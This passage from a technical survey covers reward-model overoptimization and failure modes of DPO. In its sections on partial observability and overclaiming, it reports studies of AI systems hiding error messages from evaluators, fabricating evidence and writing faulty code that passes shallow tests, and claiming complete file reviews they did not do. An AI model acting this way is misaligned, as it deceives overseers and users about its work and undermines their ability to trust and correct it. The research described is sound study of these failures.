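Kwa and colleagues think the gold score fell because error and usefulness were not independent. For example, a reward model may be most wrong about answers that are bad in some unfamiliar way. They also show that an error can average zero at every level of usefulness and still do harm. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that were overrated by chance, and these become more common among the selected answers as selection gets harder.

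Solving for the optimal policy can show the same rise and fall in true reward without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a tiny model in which the proxy overrates some rare, bad outputs. The true reward starts at 0.31. As β falls, the optimal policy first shifts toward good outputs, and the true reward climbs to about 0.67. The policy then shifts toward the overrated outputs, and the true reward drops to 0.40 by β = 0.05.

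Can anyone predict where the gains will end? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL of K from its start, the true reward can rise by at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, the data cannot support any further gain. Collecting more data raises the ceiling very slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons multiplies it by only about 1.4. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-n and also the optimal policy itself, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. With noiseless labels the predicted curve explained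 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used the formula for π* to forecast how human ratings would change. For a small KL d, the gain is approximately A√d + Bd, where A measures how closely the proxy tracks human ratings and B measures whether that relationship strengthens or weakens among high-scoring items. They estimated both from 30% of a set of rated texts and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than with A alone. But they checked only KLs up to 0.1, far smaller than those Gao and colleagues studied, and the method does not forecast a later decline. When they trained a model with DPO, the real gain was about half what the optimal policy would have achieved at the same KL.

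### What each reward model paid for

The gold reward does not always fall in newer runs with a KL penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxy reward models from both families. Depending on the pairing, 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. But the gold reward leveled off, never falling more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty.

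The wasted reward went to different behaviors under the two reward models. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty. Models trained against it invented such details in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%. Models trained against the Llama reward model instead left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer.

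Training hardly changed sycophancy, measured by how often the models adopted a user's wrong suggestion, and neither reward model's scores depended much on whether an answer did so. This matches the ratio formula, under which two answers with equal reward keep the relative probability they had in the reference model. An exploit will therefore persist if the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes it, and will become more common if the reward model rewards it.

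An auditor could have predicted the fabrication from the Qwen reward model's scores on the starting models' answers. The Llama case would have been harder to predict, because the Llama reward model favored neither fabricated nor honest answers from the untrained Qwen model, and it favored deflecting the question only in answers from trained models.

A small reported KL doesn't prove that training is safe either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose, yet the logged KL only went from 0.0009 to 0.007. If those KLs were measured over whole sampled answers to the same questions, average accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 points. The log may therefore give an average per token, which would be much smaller than the KL of a whole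 answer. Chance may also account for part of the drop, because the test set had only 84 questions. An auditor has to check what a KL figure measures before comparing it with figures from other sources.

### When more optimization turns harmful

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall in true reward geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is an arrow pointing in the direction that raises its score fastest. If the arrows for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, following the proxy's arrow through the interior of the solid raises both. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower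 the true reward.

Suppose a robot has three hours a day and starts by dividing them equally between idling, cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic. An hour in the kitchen is truly worth 2 points and an hour in the attic 1, but the proxy swaps the two values. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to turn idle time into attic time, which lifts the proxy score from 3 to 5 and the true score from 3 to 4. With no idle time left, the robot can gain more proxy reward only by taking time from the kitchen. By the end it spends all three hours in the attic, with a proxy score of 6 and a true score back at 3.

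This leads to a rule for when to stop. If the designers are confident that the two arrows are at most θ apart, they should stop once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the open-space rate. The robot's arrows are 60° apart, so its threshold is 87% of the open-space rate. At the face the rate drops to 50%, so the rule stops the robot there, which is exactly where its true score peaks.

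Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, with proxies made by blending the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, so an auditor who predicted a fall every time would usually have been wrong. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. The guarantee is lost if θ is set too low, and both the angle and the distances would be hard to estimate for a language model.

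### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far, the proxy has imitated the true reward imperfectly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a proxy that has learned human judgments perfectly from unlimited data, but the humans could see only some of what the system did. Training then rewards how good the behavior looks to them. Let J be a policy's true average reward and J_obs the average reward that evaluators believe it earned, given what they saw.

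Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a system's policy with a truly optimal one. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better to the evaluators than the optimal policy does, and they overestimate its performance more. In overjustification, the system actually performs worse than the optimal policy, but the evaluators underestimate its performance less, as when an employee spends so long documenting the work that less of it gets done.

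They proved that at least one of these must occur if each situation always produces the same observation, the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not the best-looking one. J_obs minus J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal one, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be lower, which is overjustification.

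In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log file that the evaluator reads. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 5, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. The true average value is 0 for an attempt that leaves errors visible and −0.5 for one that hides them. But the evaluator can't tell from an empty log whether the assistant failed or never tried. If the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure, it values an empty log at −6p. This is better than the −5 for a visible failure whenever p is below 5/6 (about 83%), so below that threshold the assistant is rated higher for hiding its errors.

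In toy simulations, Lang and colleagues found that training switched between honesty and hiding exactly at the threshold they had calculated. In a second example, where the assistant could produce needlessly long logs, the results matched their calculations in all but four settings. Because the simulated evaluator followed the assumed rule exactly, these runs tested the algebra and not how people behave.

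*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a real test of the theorem a few months later, though that was not its aim. Its evaluators were short of time rather than locked out of a log, with three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten to judge a program. After reinforcement learning, they approved answers to the reading questions 6 to 9 percentage points more often and programs 14 points more often, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before training and 65% to 70% after. The model had learned to make up supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

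This fits deceptive inflation well. Lang and colleagues mention that evaluators in an experiment described in 2017 had misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. The theorem therefore made a known kind of failure precise, although the order of publication makes it look like a successful advance prediction. Wen and colleagues showed that this failure occurs with real people and ordinary training, but they did not measure overjustification.

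Current products show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with a record of the files the model had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the model had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that files had been left unopened. A user who read only the report would overestimate how much work the model had done, as Lang and colleagues would expect. However, Smyth and colleagues did not compare the models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether the models learned this behavior from the reward.

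## Did optimum analysis foresee how preference optimization fails?

DPO's loss comes from the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, so the analysis of optimal policies also applies to it. Researchers worked out what the DPO optimum looks like within months of the method's publication, and tests on language models followed. Because the analysis came first, DPO is a fair test of whether such analysis predicts anything.

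### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the rearranged formula for the optimum, in which an answer's reward is β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. They combined it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons. It gives every answer a single score r and sets the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b at

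P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Z cancels in the subtraction, so nobody has to compute it by summing over every possible answer. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, define the gap as

h = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)).

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(β·h), which falls as the gap grows from zero.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and enough comparisons cover every answer, the policy with the lowest loss is the one that reinforcement learning would reach with the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the compared answers come from the reference model. If a dataset came from another model, they recommend first fine-tuning on its preferred answers to bring the reference model closer to the data. Real datasets are finite and leave out nearly all possible answers, and these gaps cause both of the failures that researchers derived.

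### When one answer always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the case where people always prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that is preferred 80% of the time has a reward log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than the other answer's. At 99% the difference is about 4.6, and at 100% it is infinite.

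In the optimal policy, a reward difference of 1.39 multiplies the winner's odds by 16 at β = 0.5 and by 4 at β = 1, so a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. An infinite difference gives the loser zero probability at every β. The objective from which DPO was derived still includes the KL penalty, but raising the penalty's weight, β, has no effect when the difference is infinite.

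People rarely agree unanimously, but small samples of them often do. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all pick it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). A pair with one label always looks unanimous, and the 170,000 dialogues in one of DPO's first experiments had one label each. A language model can't fit every label separately, because all the pairs share its parameters and conflicting labels on similar prompts partly average out. The argument therefore applies to the optimum of a model flexible enough to fit every label.

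In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model that best fits the same data would also have to assign infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that real reward models underfit, partly because developers regularize them. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty keeps working. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

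Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with

(h − 1/(2β))².

The gap now has a finite target, and the loss pushes the gap back if it overshoots. At β = 1 the target is 0.5, which multiplies the winner's odds by 1.65. If two answers start out equally likely, the winner ends up with a probability of 62%. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the winner ends up at 99.3%.

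Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on problems with three possible answers and no language model. In one problem, the data had one comparison for each pair of answers and ranked a over b over c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all its probability on a for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was high. They also report that DPO pushes the probability of an answer that never wins a comparison to zero, regardless of β. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they left tests on language models to future work.

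### Answers that nobody compared

The DPO loss can also leave some bad outputs unpenalized. Suppose a model can give a helpful answer, a rude one or a page of gibberish. The data contain a single comparison, in which the helpful answer beat the rude one, and β = 0.5.

| Policy | Helpful | Rude | Gibberish | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.69 | 0 |
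| A | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| B | 9% | 0.9% | 90.1% | 0.27 | 3.87 |

Policies A and B have the same loss because the helpful answer is ten times as likely as the rude one in both. The loss depends only on that ratio, so the gibberish can take almost all the probability without raising the loss. IPO also gives the two policies the same loss, since it depends on the same ratio. An appendix to the published version of the IPO paper (2024) works through a similar case that has infinitely many optimal policies. The paper's proof that the optimum is unique assumes that the comparisons cover every answer the policy can give.

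Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made this their main argument against DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that they used to train a policy against a separate reward model. They proved that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss, but that other policies minimize it too. In their example, the reference model never gives the third answer, yet a policy that gives it 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss. PPO can't reach that policy because the KL penalty for giving an answer the reference model never gives is infinite.

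That zero matters because a language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. With nonzero probabilities, policy B is also the exact KL-penalized optimum for a reward model that scores gibberish 3.1 points above the helpful answer. A single comparison between two other answers cannot rule out such a reward model. PPO's advantage must therefore come from how it works in practice. A separate reward model may judge unfamiliar answers sensibly, and because PPO samples answers during training, the KL penalty acts on answers missing from the dataset.

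Xu and colleagues saw this in a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers rare.

They then trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset of comparisons about safety. The starting model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. When they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO, the rate reached 71.8%. This fits their diagnosis that the comparisons were too far from what the model would normally write, but fine-tuning on safe answers also teaches safety directly, which could explain some or all of the gain.

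The worst result came from competitive programming, where DPO trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on correct and incorrect solutions from the dataset. The model's pass rate fell from 15.2% to zero, while PPO reached 22.4%. Many of the DPO model's programs were meaningless, which is consistent with a drift toward answers outside the data, but Xu and colleagues did not trace which outputs gained probability.

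### Summaries that improved and then got worse

A few months later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and a third preference loss, SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

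As the KL from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with separate reward models. Their curve for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates here, though a quadratic in the square root of the KL fitted about as well. Runs that moved far from the starting model typically did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately.

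IPO did better than the other losses, but the smaller models still got worse with it. It ended at lower KLs for the same β, as its finite target would suggest, and the largest model showed little or no decline. In a separate toy problem with one preferred and one rejected sequence, IPO and the other two losses all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. IPO's finite target stops the gap between preferred and rejected answers from growing forever, but it adds no constraint on the probability of unseen answers.

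### Which failures did anyone derive first?

Rafailov and colleagues reported a possible symptom in their 2023 paper, before any of the derivations. They noticed a slight late drop in DPO's win rate on dialogues and asked whether it was overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had already measured overoptimization in 2022, so researchers could suspect that DPO might have it too without an optimum analysis.

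The deterministic-preference argument dates from October 2023, eight months before the summarization experiments. It predicted that DPO would control the KL poorly and that IPO would control it better, and the comparison of the two losses confirmed both predictions. The fall in quality followed less clearly from the argument. A policy that always gives one answer is not a failure if people really do always prefer that answer. It does harm only if the unanimity is an accident of sampling or something else goes wrong.

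Xu and colleagues published their theorem about unseen answers together with their language-model results in April 2024, and the paper doesn't show which came first. Under the cautious rule for such cases, the theorem counts as an after-the-fact explanation. It also proves only that there is a tie, like the one between the two reporters in the diamond example, and doesn't establish what training will do.

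### Is the KL penalty simply too weak?

In July 2024, after these failures were known, Huang, Zhan and colleagues published a more general diagnosis in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that a KL penalty does too little to discourage a policy from making a rare answer common. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries and the new policy gives it half the time. The answer is now 500 times as likely, but the KL penalty uses only the logarithm of this ratio, about 6.2. The answer's estimated reward is also unreliable, because the data contain few examples of it.

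They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which counts the ratio itself, 500. They also prove that this divergence limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. In the DPO loss, they replace log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, and cap extreme values. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the KL optimum can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as before, while the combined penalty limits the increase to roughly 11 times.

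One of their examples has four possible answers: a safe one worth 0.5, a common one worth 0, and two rare ones, one worth 1 and the other 0. Suppose the reference model gives the safe answer half the time and each rare answer once in 2,000 tries. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare answer, in which case the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, the DPO optimum at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. The χ² version gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99%.

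Raising β to 0.15 mostly fixes DPO's failure here, with the safe answer at 94%. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that in some problems no β works well: if β is low, the policy follows bad reward estimates, and if it is high, the policy stays too close to a mediocre reference model. They prove that the χ² version competes with any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas the known guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every candidate policy. They also show that the popular fix of adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss does not provide the stronger guarantee in general.

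The χ² guarantee assumes that the pairs come from the reference model, which is often false because developers train small models on answers written by larger ones. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by training several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favoring answers to which all of them give a reasonable probability. Its guarantee covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, but the method also beat DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) extends its method to the combined KL and χ² penalty, and *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) makes DPO more cautious by using uncertainty ranges for the hidden rewards.

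### Real runs stop far short of the optimum

A defender of DPO can reply that training never reaches any of these optima. The three-answer experiment used each comparison about 54,000 times, while the summarization runs used each comparison once. A pair's effect on training also weakens as its gap grows, falling to about 1/75 of its initial strength by the time β·h reaches 5. If real runs reached the optimum for pairs with a single label, β would make no difference, but in the summarization experiments it clearly affected the final KL under all three losses.

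This is a good reply to the claim that DPO ignores the reference model regardless of β. DPO can also work well in practice. In the 2023 experiments, its summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

However, the runs that got worse were also far from the optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy, but the developer has to know when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs indicated much about the quality of its summaries. Barla and colleagues also consider the loss on held-out pairs an unreliable signal. A developer therefore has to generate answers during training and have people or another model judge them, which gives up some of DPO's simplicity.

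Another remedy is to collect fresh samples. Xu and colleagues had the model write new answers, labeled them with a reward model, trained with DPO and repeated the process. After two rounds, 99.7% of answers were safe, matching PPO, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's. On programming problems, where tests provided nearly perfect labels, this iterative version still did worse than the model before preference training. Some of those samples were not fresh, because the researchers used a correct program from the dataset when the model failed to write one. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that missing coverage is the whole explanation.

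*GAW-PO* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In its experiments, ordinary DPO performed best at a β of about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, as one would expect if weak regularization were the cause. But a rejected answer usually contains many good words, and DPO lowers their probabilities along with those of the bad ones. When the researchers changed how much each token counted in the loss, performance kept improving as β fell. Weak regularization therefore did not have to make performance decline, and at least part of the damage seems to have come from which tokens the loss pushed up or down.

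## Can the gradient of a preference loss show which answers will lose probability?

Because real DPO runs stop far short of the optimum, it helps to look at the gradient behind a single training step. The gradient can explain why training a model to prefer an answer often makes that answer less likely, even though the DPO loss seems designed to prevent this. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss improves while the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls.

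### What one DPO step does

For a preferred answer w, a rejected answer l and the gap h defined earlier, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L = −β·σ(−β·h)·[∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)].

Training takes a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient. In the bracket, ∇log π(w) is the parameter change that would raise the preferred answer's log-probability fastest, and subtracting ∇log π(l) pushes the rejected answer's log-probability down. The factor σ(−β·h) is the pair's weight, which equals 1/2 at the start of training and shrinks as the gap grows. The reference model affects the step only through this weight. A higher β makes the step larger at first but makes the weight shrink sooner.

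The two terms in the bracket push the preferred answer's likelihood up and the rejected one's down, as Rafailov and colleagues described, but the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −10 to −12 and the rejected one's from −11 to −20. If the starting model is the reference, the difference relative to the reference grows from 0 to 7, and at β = 0.1 the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.40. The preferred answer becomes about seven times less likely (e² ≈ 7.4), and the rejected one about 8,000 times less likely.

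Logarithms also make it easy to lower the loss by reducing the rejected answer's probability, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. Cutting that probability from 1% to 0.1% widens the gap in log-probability between the two answers by 2.3. Training would have to raise the preferred answer's probability from 1% to 10% to widen the gap as much.

### When both answers fall

The two answers share all the model's parameters, so a step that lowers one can drag the other down with it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step on the pair,

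change in log π(w) ≈ C·(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l),

change in log π(l) ≈ C·(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

where C is a positive number. The preferred answer loses probability when g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖².

In a toy model with two parameters, suppose g_w = (2, 1) and g_l = (3, 2), so g_w·g_l = 8, ‖g_w‖² = 5 and ‖g_l‖² = 13. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by 3C and the rejected answer's falls by 5C. The loss still decreases because the gap between them widens by 2C.

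The probabilities of both answers can also rise, if g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_l‖². That would be bad if the rejected answer were dangerous. Yuan and colleagues saw both probabilities rise in some cases and both fall in others when they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts. The rejected answer often had the larger gradient, which allows both probabilities to fall but not both to rise.

Answers are likely to lose probability when the two in a pair share most of their words. If two solutions to an arithmetic problem differ by one digit, the shared words have similar gradients, which mostly cancel in the bracket, so little remains to keep the probability of those words from falling. Yuan and colleagues showed in simplified models that g_w·g_l grows as the answers share more tokens, even though the gradients at the tokens that differ may point in opposite directions.

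Pal and colleagues had already reported in *Smaug* (2024) that preferred answers lose probability when the two answers differ by only a few edits. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO-Positive to train a Polish language model.

### Where does the lost probability go?

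Probabilities add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of some answers, others must gain. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that the gain goes mostly to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect.

A language model gives each possible next token a score and makes its probability proportional to e^score. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and a training step pushes down the 1% token. The gradient step lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the top token gains nine, mostly from the other two tokens, which the step did not target.

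To look for this in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and the other text they tracked all became less likely. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers more slowly, from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

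If DPO does most damage when it pushes down unlikely answers, then fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers first should help, because those answers will no longer be unlikely. Models trained this way started out slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons with ordinary fine-tuned models. After four passes of DPO, they won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This fix is better evidence for the analysis than most fixes would be, because few people would have tried it otherwise. However, the extra fine-tuning may also have helped in other ways.

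Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot fully explain why preferred answers lose probability. If the 15% word in the four-word example is preferred, DPO raises its score and lowers that of the 1% word. The effects on the other scores cancel exactly, and the preferred word rises to 33%. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred answer never loses probability in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland derived squeezing, which has one-token answers and a fixed internal representation of the prompt. But the effects cancel only when both tokens follow the same text. Later in a long answer, the preceding words differ, and Ren and Sutherland had warned that squeezing becomes more complicated there.

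### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues let the model's internal representation change during training, as it does in a real model. This representation, called a hidden embedding, is a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The model also has a list of numbers for each token it can write next, and a token's score is the dot product of the two lists. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

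Suppose the first number measures how negative a word is and the second how emphatic. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The embedding shifts along (1, 0) − (1.2, 1) = (−0.2, −1). This lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and the score of "No" by 0.2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2. The two negative words are so similar that the difference between them points slightly toward "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own numbers, which favors "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

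To see this in real models, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time, using one-word answers. Each row below gives the lowest probability the preferred word reached, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, and "No" after a space |
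| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah, and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "Yes" |

Other researchers had attributed displacement to large datasets, long answers, limited model capacity, or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. But displacement occurred even in training on a single prompt with a one-word answer, so neither a large dataset nor long answers are necessary, and an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for that task. Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning, and under IPO, even though IPO sets a finite target for the gap.

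### A risk score for training pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that an auditor can compute before training. Let H(y) be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of an answer y. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, of a pair is

H(w)·H(l) − ‖H(w)‖².

This score has the same form as the condition of Yuan and colleagues, but uses internal representations instead of gradients. A higher score means a greater risk that the preferred answer will lose probability. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly. It also assumes that a set of coefficients, which can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, all equal 1, because measurements on several models showed that most were positive.

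Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They ranked its pairs by score, picked five groups of 512 ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a fresh copy of each model on each group. For every model, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by the change in the preferred answers' log-probability. Preferred answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring group and lost a lot in the highest. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. Results were similar on a second dataset and with IPO.

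The number of edits between the two answers, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a measure, did not predict the changes. They had shown the connection in controlled settings, and it may hold there but be of little use on a mixed dataset.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

A more worrying experiment used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had a model write two answers to each request, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. The training was meant only to make the model refuse.

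It had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. These models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a similar one, and probability moved to compliant answers.

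After training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the models refused more often instead of less. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the original data also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of human-labeled answers caused no displacement.

One weakness is that the score doesn't show in advance how many pairs to discard. Keeping up to 15% of them also worked, but when more were kept, refusals fell as they had on the full dataset. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. Simply counting the pairs with two refusals might also have given an auditor reason to worry, though probably not reason to expect such a large drop.

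### Did anyone predict the fall?

Rafailov and colleagues published the gradient in 2023. The condition under which a preferred answer loses probability can be derived from it in a few lines of algebra, but Yuan and colleagues published that condition in October 2024, eight months after Pal and colleagues had reported the loss. Ren and Sutherland's explanation, from July 2024, also came after that report.

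Some of DPO's inventors gave a different argument in April 2024, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits them with using theory to predict the fall. If the fine-tuning before DPO has made the model reproduce the distribution of preferred answers exactly, no other policy gives those answers a higher average log-probability, so any change that DPO makes can only lower the average. The argument is sound under that assumption, but it too came after the first reports, and it cannot cover every case because displacement also occurs in models without initial fine-tuning.

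CHES is closer to a forecast. Razin and colleagues already knew that displacement happened, but the score ranked training runs by its severity using only the data and the model before training. However, the forecast covers only groups of pairs chosen to differ widely in score, and it ranks them without estimating the amount of displacement. More importantly, it does not predict which answers will gain probability. Razin and colleagues also derived an expression for that, but found it hard to say in general which kinds of answer it favors. An auditor can therefore learn that preferred answers are at risk, but not whether their replacements will be harmful.

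The loss formula allows for displacement, but the formula alone doesn't show whether a given answer will lose probability. That depends on the gradients or hidden embeddings of the particular model, so a dataset that is safe for one model may be risky for another.

### Later tests and rival explanations

The gradient analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) failed for many preferred answers when tested on a whole dataset. Kim and colleagues proved that a training step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more comparisons than the current model implies. At the start of training, the model implies even odds, so an answer that wins its only comparison should become more likely. This happened when they took one step on a single pair, but when they took one step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers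 became less likely. They attribute this at least partly to similarities in meaning between answers in different pairs, which their theorem ignores.

This fits a result of Razin and colleagues, who showed that other preference pairs can add to the fall in an answer's probability even when they do not contradict that answer's own pair. CHES scores each pair separately, so it misses these effects.

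Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain the fall in probability without using gradients. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the KL penalty only to answers in the dataset. If t is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability, this penalty is proportional to t·log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as an answer in it, the optimal policy for this objective cuts the answer in the dataset to about 37% of its reference probability or less.

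They propose replacing t·log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. Like the earlier example with gibberish, the derivation shows that the DPO loss permits a bad outcome, but not that training will produce it.

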